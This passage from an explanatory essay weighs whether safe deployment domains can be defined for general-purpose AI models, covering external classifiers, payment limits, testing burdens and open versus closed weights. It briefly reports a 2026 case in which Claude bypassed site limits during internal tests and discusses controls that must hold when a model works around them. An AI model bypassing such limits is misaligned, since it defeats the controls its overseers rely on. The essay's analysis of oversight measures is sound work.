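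*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This resembles Waymo's withdrawal from freeways, a broad restriction that could be imposed before anyone had a reliable way to make finer distinctions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a classifier that blocks a dangerous action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier runs outside the acting model, but it can misjudge an action, a kind of error that physically disconnecting the network avoids.

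### What each position would have to show

Someone who wants to state a domain for the model itself would have to name the attributes in advance, check them on each request, and show that failures are rare enough when all of them hold. The German flight tests produced this kind of evidence for a network that detects people, but Khlaaf offers no comparable result for a general-purpose model. The evidence would have to cover rewordings of the same requests, since a domain that holds for only one phrasing is useless.

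The claim that no useful domain can be stated for a general-purpose model is also hard to prove. Nobody has found attributes that predict failure, but they may still exist, and a single set that worked well would refute the claim. Its supporters would have to show that failures are about as common inside any practical domain as outside it. The concentration of errors in visual tasks suggests that this is false in at least one case.

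Supporters of defining domains for deployments have to show that the controls hold even when a model tries to work around them, and that they cover the harm that matters. The agent's payment limit meets both conditions for financial harm from its payments. It doesn't prevent a phishing email, which causes harm after leaving through a permitted channel, so the case for deployment domains is stronger for accidents than for misuse.

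It also requires a great deal of evidence. If a thousand deployments each had to meet a failure limit of 1 in 10,000, each would need roughly 30,000 random tests, or about 30 million in total. Tests of the shared model could replace some of these, but not those that depend on a deployment's own tools and users.

### Open weights

A developer has less control over how a model is deployed after releasing its weights, the trained numbers that anyone can then download and run. A company that keeps its weights private can require a login, limit the model's tools and withdraw access. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a narrower domain, but it can't enforce that domain on copies people have already downloaded or detect when those copies are used outside it.

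A deployer may still have good control over an open-weight model. The tax office could run one on its own computers with no internet connection, so no outside company could change the model after the office had tested it. Open release moves control from the developer to whoever runs each copy, including people who want no limits.

Narayanan and Kapoor think open and closed release differ less than many people expect, because the main defences against misuse, such as email scanners, are outside the model in both cases. They would judge each risk by how much a release adds to what people can already do. On that measure, in 2024 they considered the added risk from open models low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically and substantial for producing intimate images without consent. Models have since become much better at hacking.

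Narayanan and Kapoor see one notable advantage in closed models, since the developer can review an account's requests afterwards and identify misuse. An account may contain hundreds of requests, which give an investigator far more information than a model has when answering one of them. They propose that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This would restore some control over open-weight models that run on commercial servers, but not over a copy on someone's own machine.
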